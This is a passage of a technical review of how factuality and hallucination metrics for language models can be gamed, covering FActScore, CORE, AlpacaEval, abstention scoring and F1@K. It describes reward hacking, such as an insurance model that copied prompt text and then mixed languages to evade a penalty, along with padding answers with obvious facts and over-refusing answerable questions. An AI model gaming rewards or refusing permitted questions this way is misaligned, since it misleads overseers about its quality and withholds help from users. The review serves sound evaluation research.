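GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on FActScore with obvious facts than Mistral did with real biographies, even though GPT-2 contains very little information about most of the biographies' subjects. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model gains from repeating a fact only if it can produce a true one.

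Training on obvious facts raised Mistral's FActScore by 29 points, more than the 23-point average gain that Chen and colleagues achieved with reinforcement learning, though they used a different model and metric. Precision alone therefore can't show whether a gain of that size is real. Chen and colleagues' model also made more supported claims, but repeating claims would have raised that count too. GPT-4o's slight preference for their model's answers over the base model's is better evidence against repetition.

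Training on obvious facts helps less when the ordinary answers are already accurate. On medical questions, Mistral's ordinary answers scored 83.4% on SAFE, and the version trained on obvious facts scored 83.6%.

CORE applies two tests to the extracted claims. The first is for repetition. If one claim implies another, CORE keeps at most one of the two. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so they can't both count.

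The second test is for informativeness. CORE starts from a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". It then uses a language model to estimate how likely each claim $c$ is, given one of these statements, and assigns the claim a weight:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\left(-\log P(c \mid h)\right).$$

Suppose the model estimates that a person has a 99% probability of being human and a 0.1% probability of having piloted the Apollo 11 command module. Using natural logarithms, the first claim has a weight of about 0.01 and the second about 6.9. From the sets of claims that pass the repetition test, CORE selects the one with the highest total weight. It also excludes claims that the statements in $H$ already imply. The metric then computes precision from the remaining claims.

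With CORE, Mistral's ordinary answers scored higher than any of the useless ones. The ordinary answers' score fell by less than five points on biographies but by 12 points on medical questions, perhaps because the easy claims that CORE removed were more often true. CORE would probably also remove most of the vague one-sentence biography of Gregor Wentzel. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that CORE stops every form of manipulation, and it can fail if the language models it uses are wrong about what a claim implies.

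### Hiding errors among true claims

Obvious facts can also offset real errors in a score. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies and made each supported claim false with probability one half. They then added sentences from the models trained on obvious facts or repetition. With enough of these sentences, the biographies with planted errors scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never on CORE.

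In the base model's answer from the table, turning 6 of the 12 supported claims into false ones lowers precision from 60% to 30%, and adding 16 obvious truths raises it to 61% (22 of 36). The factual error rate is still 25% after those 16 additions, and it takes 41 to bring it below the original 15%. The number of errors per answer rises from 3 to 9 and stays there, because adding true claims doesn't change it.

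The filler that Amatya and colleagues found can hide errors in the same way, even without deliberate manipulation. CORE's two tests may miss it, because facts about a related subject can be distinct and informative, like those about garden designers in the answer on Diego Suarez. Jiang and colleagues therefore let users multiply each weight by a relevance score of 0 or 1.

### Stock phrases and copied text

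When a model summarises a document, a metric can check the summary against that document. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six such metrics by looking for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries, such as the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary follows from the document.

On four of the metrics, which run from 0 to 1, these phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding them to a real summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15 points, about as much as having a person correct its errors. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace admit they picked for effect, the score of a summary about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

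Adding random sentences copied from the source document to a summary that contained an error also raised its score on most metrics, often by as much as fixing the error. The copied sentences agree with the document, but they don't correct the error.

The stock phrases barely changed the scores from the sixth metric, a GPT-4o-mini judge prompted to assess consistency. However, the judge sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. When the document contained false information, it scored a true but unsupported summary higher than a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate.

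Ramprasad and Wallace consider the objection that the metrics were not designed to score text like their phrases. But training can lead models to produce such text. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening when models were trained for insurance questions at the Chinese company Ant Group. The reward came partly from the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a classifier that checks whether a source document fully supports a summary.

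Any document supports its own sentences, so copying is an easy way to earn this reward, and the model began to repeat text from its prompt word for word. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, but it led to another problem, as did the next one:

| Version | Change to the reward | Problem during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward based on HHEM | The model copied text from the prompt |
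| 2 | Penalty for long overlaps in wording | It mixed Chinese and English, which avoided the overlap check |
| 3 | Penalty for mixing languages | It used repetitive sentence patterns |
| 4 | Penalty for repetitive patterns | None reported |

The final 32-billion-parameter model had an HHEM hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for the model it started from. But HHEM was part of the training reward, and a model that only copied its source should score close to 0%, so the low rate is weak evidence that the answers are good. Zhu and colleagues don't report rates for the first three versions, which might well have been lower.

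Better evidence comes from a blind comparison on real customer questions, which used a larger version of the model. Evaluators rated 92.5% of its answers as factual, compared with 89.6% for a general model fine-tuned on the same business data. They also preferred its answers more often, although these were only slightly longer. These results suggest that the finished model doesn't simply copy, but they reflect the whole training process, so they don't show what the HHEM reward contributed.

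### A fixed text that wins over the judge

A useless system can also get a good win rate. Zheng and colleagues submitted the same text as the answer to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0 and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. But simple texts written to persuade the judge won less than 1% of comparisons.

Correcting for length raised the fixed text's win rate by almost ten points, from a raw 76.9%, because the text was short. A high win rate therefore doesn't guarantee a useful answer, though the judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023 and newer judges may reject the same text. A claim-level measure would expose this system because its detail level is zero.

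### Answer length as a hallucination detector

Trivial baselines also help test hallucination detectors, which are meant to predict whether an answer is wrong without looking up evidence. One such baseline is to flag every answer, as the consistency evaluator in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues nearly did.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses a slightly more complex baseline, which predicts that longer answers are more likely to be wrong. The study compares it with published detectors on three sets of short factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini labels each answer correct or incorrect. One detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. Eigenscore measures similar variation in the model's internal activations, and perplexity measures how unlikely the words of its answer are under the model's probabilities.

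The table gives the AUROC of each detector, averaged over the three question sets. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
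| Variation in the length of several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, average length did better than every published detector except semantic entropy. For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy both did better than all three length measures. Some of the detectors may be measuring much the same thing as length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

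Fine-tuning often makes answers shorter. A detector that mostly responds to length will then report fewer hallucinations, even if the model is just as likely to be wrong. A developer can check for this by comparing the base and fine-tuned models on answer length alone. If length gives the same result as the detector, the detector adds no evidence that hallucinations fell.

The labels used to test a detector can depend on length too. Many earlier studies labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold, whether or not they were correct. In the same study, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the measured AUROC on one question set from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no information.

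In a test on 200 answers, people's judgements agreed much better with the GPT-4o-mini judge (F1 score 0.83) than with ROUGE (0.57). However, the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two measures disagreed, so the difference is probably smaller for answers in general.

### Which second measure catches each baseline

Each baseline shows what a measure misses, and a second measure can usually fill that gap:

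| Baseline | Measures on which it does well | Measure that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Truthfulness, number of false claims | Abstention rate on answerable questions |
| Gives one safe fact | Precision, factual error rate, abstention rate | Detail level |
| Repeats one fact | The same, and detail level | Number of distinct supported claims |
| States obvious truths | The same, and number of distinct claims | Informativeness, as in CORE, or human ratings of detail |
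| Recites an unrelated article | The same, and informativeness | Relevance filter or win rate |
| Copies the source | Any measure of support by that source | Overlap in wording with the source |
| Sends a fixed text to win over the judge | Win rate | Detail level |
| Flags long answers as wrong | AUROC of a hallucination detector | AUROC among answers of similar length |

The formulas show which measures a baseline can exploit, but a developer should also run the baselines through the actual evaluation. This shows whether the program removes repeated claims and how it scores empty answers, which a description of the metric may not mention. The test needs only a script, a few fixed texts, and, for the baseline that states obvious truths, a template that inserts the subject's name.

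The second measure can also have flaws. Mixing two languages got around the insurance model's overlap penalty, and the relevance filter that Amatya and colleagues used also removed many relevant claims. So after adding a measure, a developer has to rerun the baselines and check that the new measure doesn't penalise good answers.

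## How should refusals be counted?

A model that refuses every question is easy to detect because its abstention rate is 100%. Fine-tuned models usually refuse only some questions, and these refusals can raise accuracy on attempted questions while lowering accuracy on all questions. Short factual questions show this most clearly because each reply has one of three outcomes: correct, incorrect or not attempted.

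### Three outcomes and four rates

Suppose a model gets $N$ questions, answers $c$ of them correctly and $w$ incorrectly, and declines the rest.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | $c/N$ |
| Error rate over all questions | $w/N$ |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | $c/(c+w)$ |
| Coverage | $(c+w)/N$ |

Coverage is one minus the abstention rate. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, connects the two error rates as follows:

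$$R_{\text{joint}} = C \cdot R_{\text{sel}},$$

where $C$ is coverage, $R_{\text{sel}}$ is the error rate among attempted questions and $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the error rate over all questions. The error rate over all questions can therefore fall because the model is wrong less often when it answers, or simply because it answers less.

Suppose a base model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. After fine-tuning, it answers only 300 and gets 180 right.

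| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 180 |
| Incorrect | 600 | 120 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 700 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 40% | 18% |
| Error rate over all questions | 60% | 12% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 40% | 60% |
| Coverage | 100% | 30% |

Accuracy falls by 22 points if the 700 refusals stay in the denominator and rises by 20 points if they don't. The error rate over all questions falls by 48 points, mostly because the fine-tuned model answers fewer questions. If the base model had declined 700 questions at random, it would have made about 180 errors. The fine-tuned model made 120, so only 6 of the 48 points have another cause.

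### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks report accuracy over all questions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than a refusal.

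The paper also explains why models have gaps in their knowledge, which they fill by guessing. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but accuracy-only scoring gives developers a reason not to.

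Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its grading rules suggest that an honest refusal may score lower than a fair answer with some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the mainstream benchmarks to change their scoring. They think a few additional hallucination tests would be outweighed by the existing benchmarks.

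OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of the newer model, although o4-mini makes nearly three times as many errors. On the questions each model attempted, o4-mini's accuracy is about 24%, compared with 46% for the newer model.

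In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who selects for accuracy would reject it.

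This shows that accuracy penalises a method that reduces hallucination, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers selecting for accuracy. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to the rewards used in training. If a reward favours long, confident answers over accurate ones, training will push the model towards detailed fabrications. Evidence from Chen and colleagues and others suggests that this effect depends on the reward's other terms.

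### The price of a wrong answer

A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing risky. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and a refusal 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ for wrong answers, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $\lambda = 3$ the threshold is 75%, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold $t$ and set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. Their 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. Scoring wrong answers 0 and refusals $t$ has the same effect as the corresponding penalty and ranks models in the same order.

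In the example with 1,000 questions, the base model scores $400 - 600\lambda$ and the fine-tuned model $180 - 120\lambda$. The fine-tuned model is better when

$$480\lambda > 220, \qquad \text{so when} \qquad \lambda > 0.46.$$

If the fine-tuned model gives the same answers as the base model to the 300 questions it attempts, then the base model got 220 of the other 700 right, or 31%. When a wrong answer loses 0.46 points, guessing breaks even at 31% accuracy. So the fine-tuned model scores higher exactly when guessing on the questions it declined would, on average, lose points. With a penalty above 1.5, a model that refuses everything would outscore both.

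The ranking of the two OpenAI models reverses at a much lower penalty. The newer one scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points, and it is hard to think of a use in which false answers deserve a smaller one.

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 and reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. On this scale, the base model in the example would score −20 and the fine-tuned one 6. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate" with a different denominator. It divides wrong answers by all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including refusals.

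This rate is 100% for the base model and 15% for the fine-tuned one. A model that never refuses would score 100% even if it got 95% of the questions right. In mid-2026, the rate was reportedly 28% for GLM-5.2, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, among the questions it doesn't get right, not how many of its answers are false.

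### What fine-tuning did on SimpleQA

The common benchmark of Amatya and colleagues also included 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The number of incorrect answers below follows from the published accuracy and abstention rates:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy over attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% |
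| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% |

FLAME's accuracy over attempted questions rose by 3.4 points because it declined 39 more questions than the base model, while its accuracy over all questions stayed about the same. With fewer than 200 attempts per model, this increase could easily be due to chance. The additional refusals still look reasonable, since FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer correct ones. It therefore scores higher than the base model at any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.05.

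FactGRPO and FAITH have the highest accuracy over all questions, but also by far the most errors. FactGRPO gained 18 correct answers and 380 wrong ones. Amatya and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two accuracy rates, which is also highest for FactGRPO, at 0.066 compared with 0.057 for the base model. Combining the two rates doesn't help here because neither directly penalizes errors. With a penalty of 1 per error, every model in the table scores below zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

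The same training can also move refusals in opposite directions on different questions. FactGRPO's abstention rate fell from 81.2% to 41.4% on SimpleQA but rose from 10.8% to 36.8% on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions it attempted fell from 46.6% to 36.6%, so refusing more did not make its remaining answers more reliable. The change in refusals came almost entirely from the supervised stage, as the model already declined 41.6% of SimpleQA questions before reinforcement learning began.

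KnowRL's row in the table shows the version that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves. The original developers' released model behaves very differently. On 500 SimpleQA questions, scored with the developers' own method, the results were:

| | Model before KnowRL | Released KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy (refusals excluded) | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Refusals | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
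| Incorrect answers | 440 | 33 |

Reported accuracy nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The gain comes entirely from removing refusals from the denominator, and one more correct answer would have raised the score from 5.7% to 8.6%. A model that knows so few of the answers should decline most of these questions, and avoiding 407 errors is worth losing seven correct answers under almost any penalty for wrong answers. But the model improved at declining questions, and the reported accuracy makes it look as if it knows more.

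KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each gives the rule above with $\lambda = 2$, so a model earns more on average by refusing whenever it is less than two-thirds likely to be right. In four of the training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model refused 97–100% of questions. In a fifth, which used both the supervised stage and the lower learning rate described in the original paper, it refused only about 0.2%. The reward therefore creates an incentive to refuse, but other training choices determine whether the model follows it.

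FAITH also rewards appropriate refusals, but the retrained model almost never refused. FAITH's estimator classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in four datasets as unknown, yet the model refused at most 0.03% of the questions in any of them.

### Does it help to state the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. A benchmark could then test whether the model adjusts. In their case study, four frontier models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that, at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always declines.

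Moon tested the proposal on three training stages from each of four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. After Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91%.

A model that compares its confidence with the threshold should decline more often when the threshold rises. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same. One OLMo 3 model did this on 40% of the questions.

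With the added line, the models declined so often that their refusal rate had little room to rise. That can't explain the result without the line, where the rate started much lower and still fell. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, and they still barely responded to the threshold.

These results show that a higher abstention rate after a prompt change is poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes. They don't refute the argument about incentives, because nobody had trained these models under the proposed scoring.

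Fine-tuning for this purpose had mixed results. Moon trained an OLMo 3 model to answer only when its estimated probability of being right exceeded a stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the looser, untrained threshold of 30%. At 75%, it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity still made it answer 93% of questions. The same method worked better on a Qwen2.5 model, which at the untrained threshold of 75% did better than it would have by always declining.

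### The curve of error against coverage

A single abstention rate can't show whether fine-tuning taught a model more, made it better at recognising its mistakes or just made it more cautious. A curve of error against coverage helps to separate these. The evaluator ranks the questions by the model's confidence in its answers, then plots the error rate when the model answers only the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The error rate rises with coverage if confidence is informative and stays flat if it isn't.

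Moon provides some real points for such a curve. The 12 models answered every question, and then judged in a new conversation whether each answer was correct. Moon used the probability that a model assigned to "true" as its confidence, after adjusting it with labelled answers, and kept only the answers above a threshold. The last two columns are rough, because they multiply the averages over the 12 models:

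| Required probability | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Correct per 1,000 questions | Incorrect per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 29% | 330 | 130 |
| 75% | 17% | 18% | 140 | 30 |
| 90% | 4% | 11% | 35 | 5 |

The models at the bottom of the table had no more factual knowledge than those at the top, but someone who saw only the error rate among answered questions could think hallucination had fallen by more than half.

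The "I abstain" line produced error rates of 16% to 19% at 7% to 9% coverage. These rates are much lower than 29%, but the models also answered far fewer questions. Moon found that at the same coverage, neither approach was clearly better at choosing which questions to answer.

A developer can use the same method to judge the fine-tuned model that answered 300 of 1,000 questions with an error rate of 40%, by comparing it with the base model's 300 most confident answers. If 120 of those are also wrong, fine-tuning did no better than a confidence threshold, which requires no training. If 150 are wrong, fine-tuning helped, and if only 75 are wrong, the threshold would have been the better choice. FLAME's additional refusals on SimpleQA removed mostly wrong answers, but Amatya and colleagues report only one level of coverage per model, so it's unclear whether the base model could have done equally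 well with a threshold.

The curve depends on the confidence score, and a poor score can make a model look worse than it is. Choosing a threshold also requires labelled questions like those the model will face. Moon adjusted the confidence scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and then applied a 75% threshold to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and did worse than if they had declined every question.

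### Refusing questions that have answers

The abstention rate treats all refusals alike, whether or not the question has an answer. Huang therefore recommends testing models on matched sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, for instance with one document that contains the answer and another that doesn't. This gives two rates:

| Rate | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal rate | unanswerable questions declined ÷ unanswerable questions asked | higher |
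| Over-refusal rate | answerable questions declined ÷ answerable questions asked | lower |

Suppose a test contains 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. A base model that declines 50 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions has an abstention rate of 25%. If a fine-tuned version declines 300 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, the rate doubles to 50%. The model now refuses 60% of the questions it should answer, up from 10%, and is no better at recognising unanswerable ones.

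A model may not know the answer to a question that has one, so it also helps to count the fine-tuned model's refusals on questions the base model answered correctly. In the example with 1,000 questions, it refuses 220 of those 400 questions, or 55%, if the two models agree on the questions they both attempt. Some of the base model's 220 correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so not every one of these refusals is a mistake. Repeating the questions or checking the base model's confidence would help identify the guesses.

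Moon found large losses of this kind. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, the released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of 500 questions. When made to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so the refusals lost about 155 correct answers. The OLMo 3 model that Moon fine-tuned on two thresholds also declined far too often. It refused 94–95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated probability above 75%.

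There is less evidence about how fine-tuning affects refusals on questions that have no answer. SimpleQA can't measure this because all of its questions have answers. AbstentionBench (2025), which Moon cites, tests models on unanswerable questions, including Tulu 3 models at several stages of training. Its main finding is that reasoning models handle these questions badly. Other studies that Moon cites fine-tuned models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Fine-tuning can therefore probably increase or decrease refusals on unanswerable questions, depending on the training.

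All these rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. A reply can avoid the question without saying "I don't know". In Moon's tests with the original wording of the rule, the language model that graded the replies classified about 20% as refusals. Only about 13% of all replies stated the refusal in their first sentence, and a search for phrases such as "not sure" would have missed the rest. For one reasoning model, the abstention rate was 20% according to the language model and 1% according to the phrase search. Human labels agreed with the language model on 97% of replies and with the phrase search on 84%. If fine-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" where it used to be evasive, the phrase search will report more refusals even if the model answers as many questions as before.

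Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because a model can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask for clarification. In Huang's example, a document states where an event took place but not when. A model asked for both should give the place and decline to give the date, which is more useful than refusing the whole question. Scoring the two parts separately would record one correct answer and one correct refusal.

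## Can one combined score replace the panel?

A combined score can rank many models quickly, and reinforcement learning needs one. But it replaces the panel only for readers who accept the trade-offs in its formula, and a small change to the formula can reverse a ranking.

### The case for a single score

A developer who can release only one of forty checkpoints of a fine-tuned model needs to rank them. The developer can't do that from a panel of metrics without deciding how many supported claims a point of precision is worth. Anyone who picks a model from a panel makes that decision, usually without writing it down. The formula for a combined score makes the decision public, so others can dispute it, and applies it to every model in the same way.

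Reinforcement learning also needs one number per answer, and the three-part reward of Chen and colleagues is a combined score of this kind.

A panel also makes it easy for developers to report selectively, which a single score fixed in advance would prevent. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and five independent measures each moved slightly up or down by chance. The probability that at least one improved would be $1 - (1/2)^5$, or 97%. Even if the developer reported only improvements that were significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding one would be about 12%. Real measures overlap, so the actual figures are lower, but a paper with five measures will usually have an improvement to report in its abstract.

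### F1@K and the choice of K

F1@K, which came with SAFE, is the most common combined score for long answers. It takes the harmonic mean of precision, $P = S/T$, and a recall $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete:

$$\text{F1@}K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

When $S \le K$, this simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. Once $S$ exceeds $K$, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change the score.

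Suppose model X makes 10 claims, of which 9 are supported, and model Y makes 30, of which 20 are supported.

| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Model Y | 30 | 20 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the same answers and labels, X leads at $K = 10$ and Y leads at $K = 20$. The order reverses at $K = 12.5$. When $K$ is small, the score ranks models mostly by precision, and when $K$ is very large, it ranks them by the number of supported claims. The order of the base and fine-tuned models from the first section, which make 20 and 8 claims respectively, also reverses, in their case at $K = 8$.

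The simplified formula also shows that F1@K can reward guessing. If an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. The base model in the common benchmark of Amatya and colleagues had an average F1@20 of 0.37 on biographies. For an answer with that score, any guess with more than a 19% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Under precision alone, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision.

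Many studies follow VeriScore and set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models produce on a dataset. A model's score then depends on which other models are in the study. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies using values of $K$ from different groups of models. The base model's F1@K was 0.442 at $K = 5$ and 0.331 at $K = 29$. The value of 5 came from a group of twelve models, including five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median.

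The six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every $K$, and on Alpaca-Fact only two nearly tied models changed places. This is somewhat reassuring, but five of the six models made similar numbers of claims per answer, whereas Y makes three times as many as X. Fine-tuning can easily produce a difference of that size. Scores with different values of $K$ also cannot be compared across studies, and the studies discussed so far used 19, 20, 32 and 100.

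Chen and colleagues report the number of supported claims instead of recall because they consider $K$ a "semi-arbitrary constant". $K$ doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer could contain, and recall can exceed 1 without the cap in the formula above. The raw count avoids both problems and lets readers decide how to weigh it against precision.

### Recall against a list of facts

Recall can instead measure how many of the facts a question calls for appear in the answer. A fixed $K$ sets the same target number of facts for a question about when Denmark joined the European Union as for one about the causes of the First World War. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions with a list of reference facts for each. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, the facts come from highly rated human answers. For the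 other 649, they come from the answers of four language models and were confirmed by a web search.

VeriFact extracts and verifies the claims, and tries to repair those that lost their context during extraction. In one example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the answer's condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. When people restored such missing context, the verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired claims, and contradicted claims became much more common.

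Scoring against a reference list identifies several useless systems that get a perfect F1@K. A system that repeats one fact 20 times, states 20 obvious truths or recites an unrelated article gets an F1@20 of 1, while the base model in the first section's example gets 0.60. With a reference list, a repeated fact counts once and an unrelated fact doesn't count.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks why English is not the official language of the United States. Llama-3.1-70B replied, correctly at the time, that the country has no official language at the federal level, but it didn't explain why. The answer's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%. That recall seems high for an answer that misses the point of the question, so many facts on the list may be near-duplicates.

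The results also depend on who wrote the list:

| Model | Precision, model-written lists | Recall | F1 | Precision, human-written lists | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.9 | 80.7% | 16.5% | 27.5 |
| Mistral-24B | 83.6% | 61.5% | 70.8 | 75.5% | 17.5% | 28.4 |

GPT-4o is ten points ahead on the model-written lists and slightly behind on the human-written ones. It was one of the four models that supplied the facts for the model-written lists, and Liu and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its score. But Mistral-24B supplied none, and its recall fell by 44 points too. The questions also differ, so the drop can't be due entirely to the lists. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the greater diversity of human answers.

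No list of reference facts is complete, so a true and useful fact may not count toward recall. Liu and colleagues left out questions with too many valid answers, such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo. For such questions, the number of supported claims may be the only practical measure of detail.

A list can also come from the base model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* samples eight answers to each question from the base model and keeps the important claims that Wikipedia supports. The method uses this checklist for training, but the checklist would also work for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because it shows how many of the base model's correct claims still appear in the fine-tuned model's answers. It leaves out facts that only the fine-tuned model mentions, so it favours the base model and shouldn't be the only measure of recall.

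### Weighted sums, products and gates

The same paper describes the ideal answer with a weighted sum,

$$U = \alpha \cdot \text{Recall} + \beta \cdot \text{Precision} + \gamma H,$$

where $H$ stands for overall quality, such as readability and following the instruction. During training, a single reward approximates this sum without searching the web. The evaluation nevertheless reports recall, precision and win rate as separate figures. Training needs one number, but that is no reason for the evaluation to stop at one.

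In a weighted sum, a high value on one measure can make up for complete failure on another. For example, a system that recites the same accurate article for every question has a precision of 100% and a win rate near 0%, so the plain average of the two is about 50%. The base model of Chen and colleagues has a precision of 45% and a win rate of 50% against itself, so its average is lower, at 47.5%. Multiplying the two measures instead gives the reciting system about 0% and the base model 22.5%.

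*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is a set of four factuality tests from Google. One test asks questions about images, and people have listed the facts that each answer should contain. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing, which is equivalent to scoring each condition 0 or 1 and multiplying the two scores.

| Model | Covers the essential facts | No contradiction | Both (accuracy) |
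|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |

The accuracy figures have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so they barely separate the two models. The components show that Gemini leaves out less and GPT-5 makes fewer errors, a difference that would matter a great deal to a user choosing between them.

A combined score should multiply the scores for each answer, not the averages across answers. If half of a model's answers are complete but wrong and the other half are correct but incomplete, the product of the averages is 25%, even though no answer is both complete and correct.

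Multiplying metrics together can give harsh scores. One answer in the FACTS paper described a mural and covered all four essential facts, but said the artist's name was in white letters inside the mural when it was in black letters below. It scored 0, the same as an answer that assigned a butterfly to the wrong genus.

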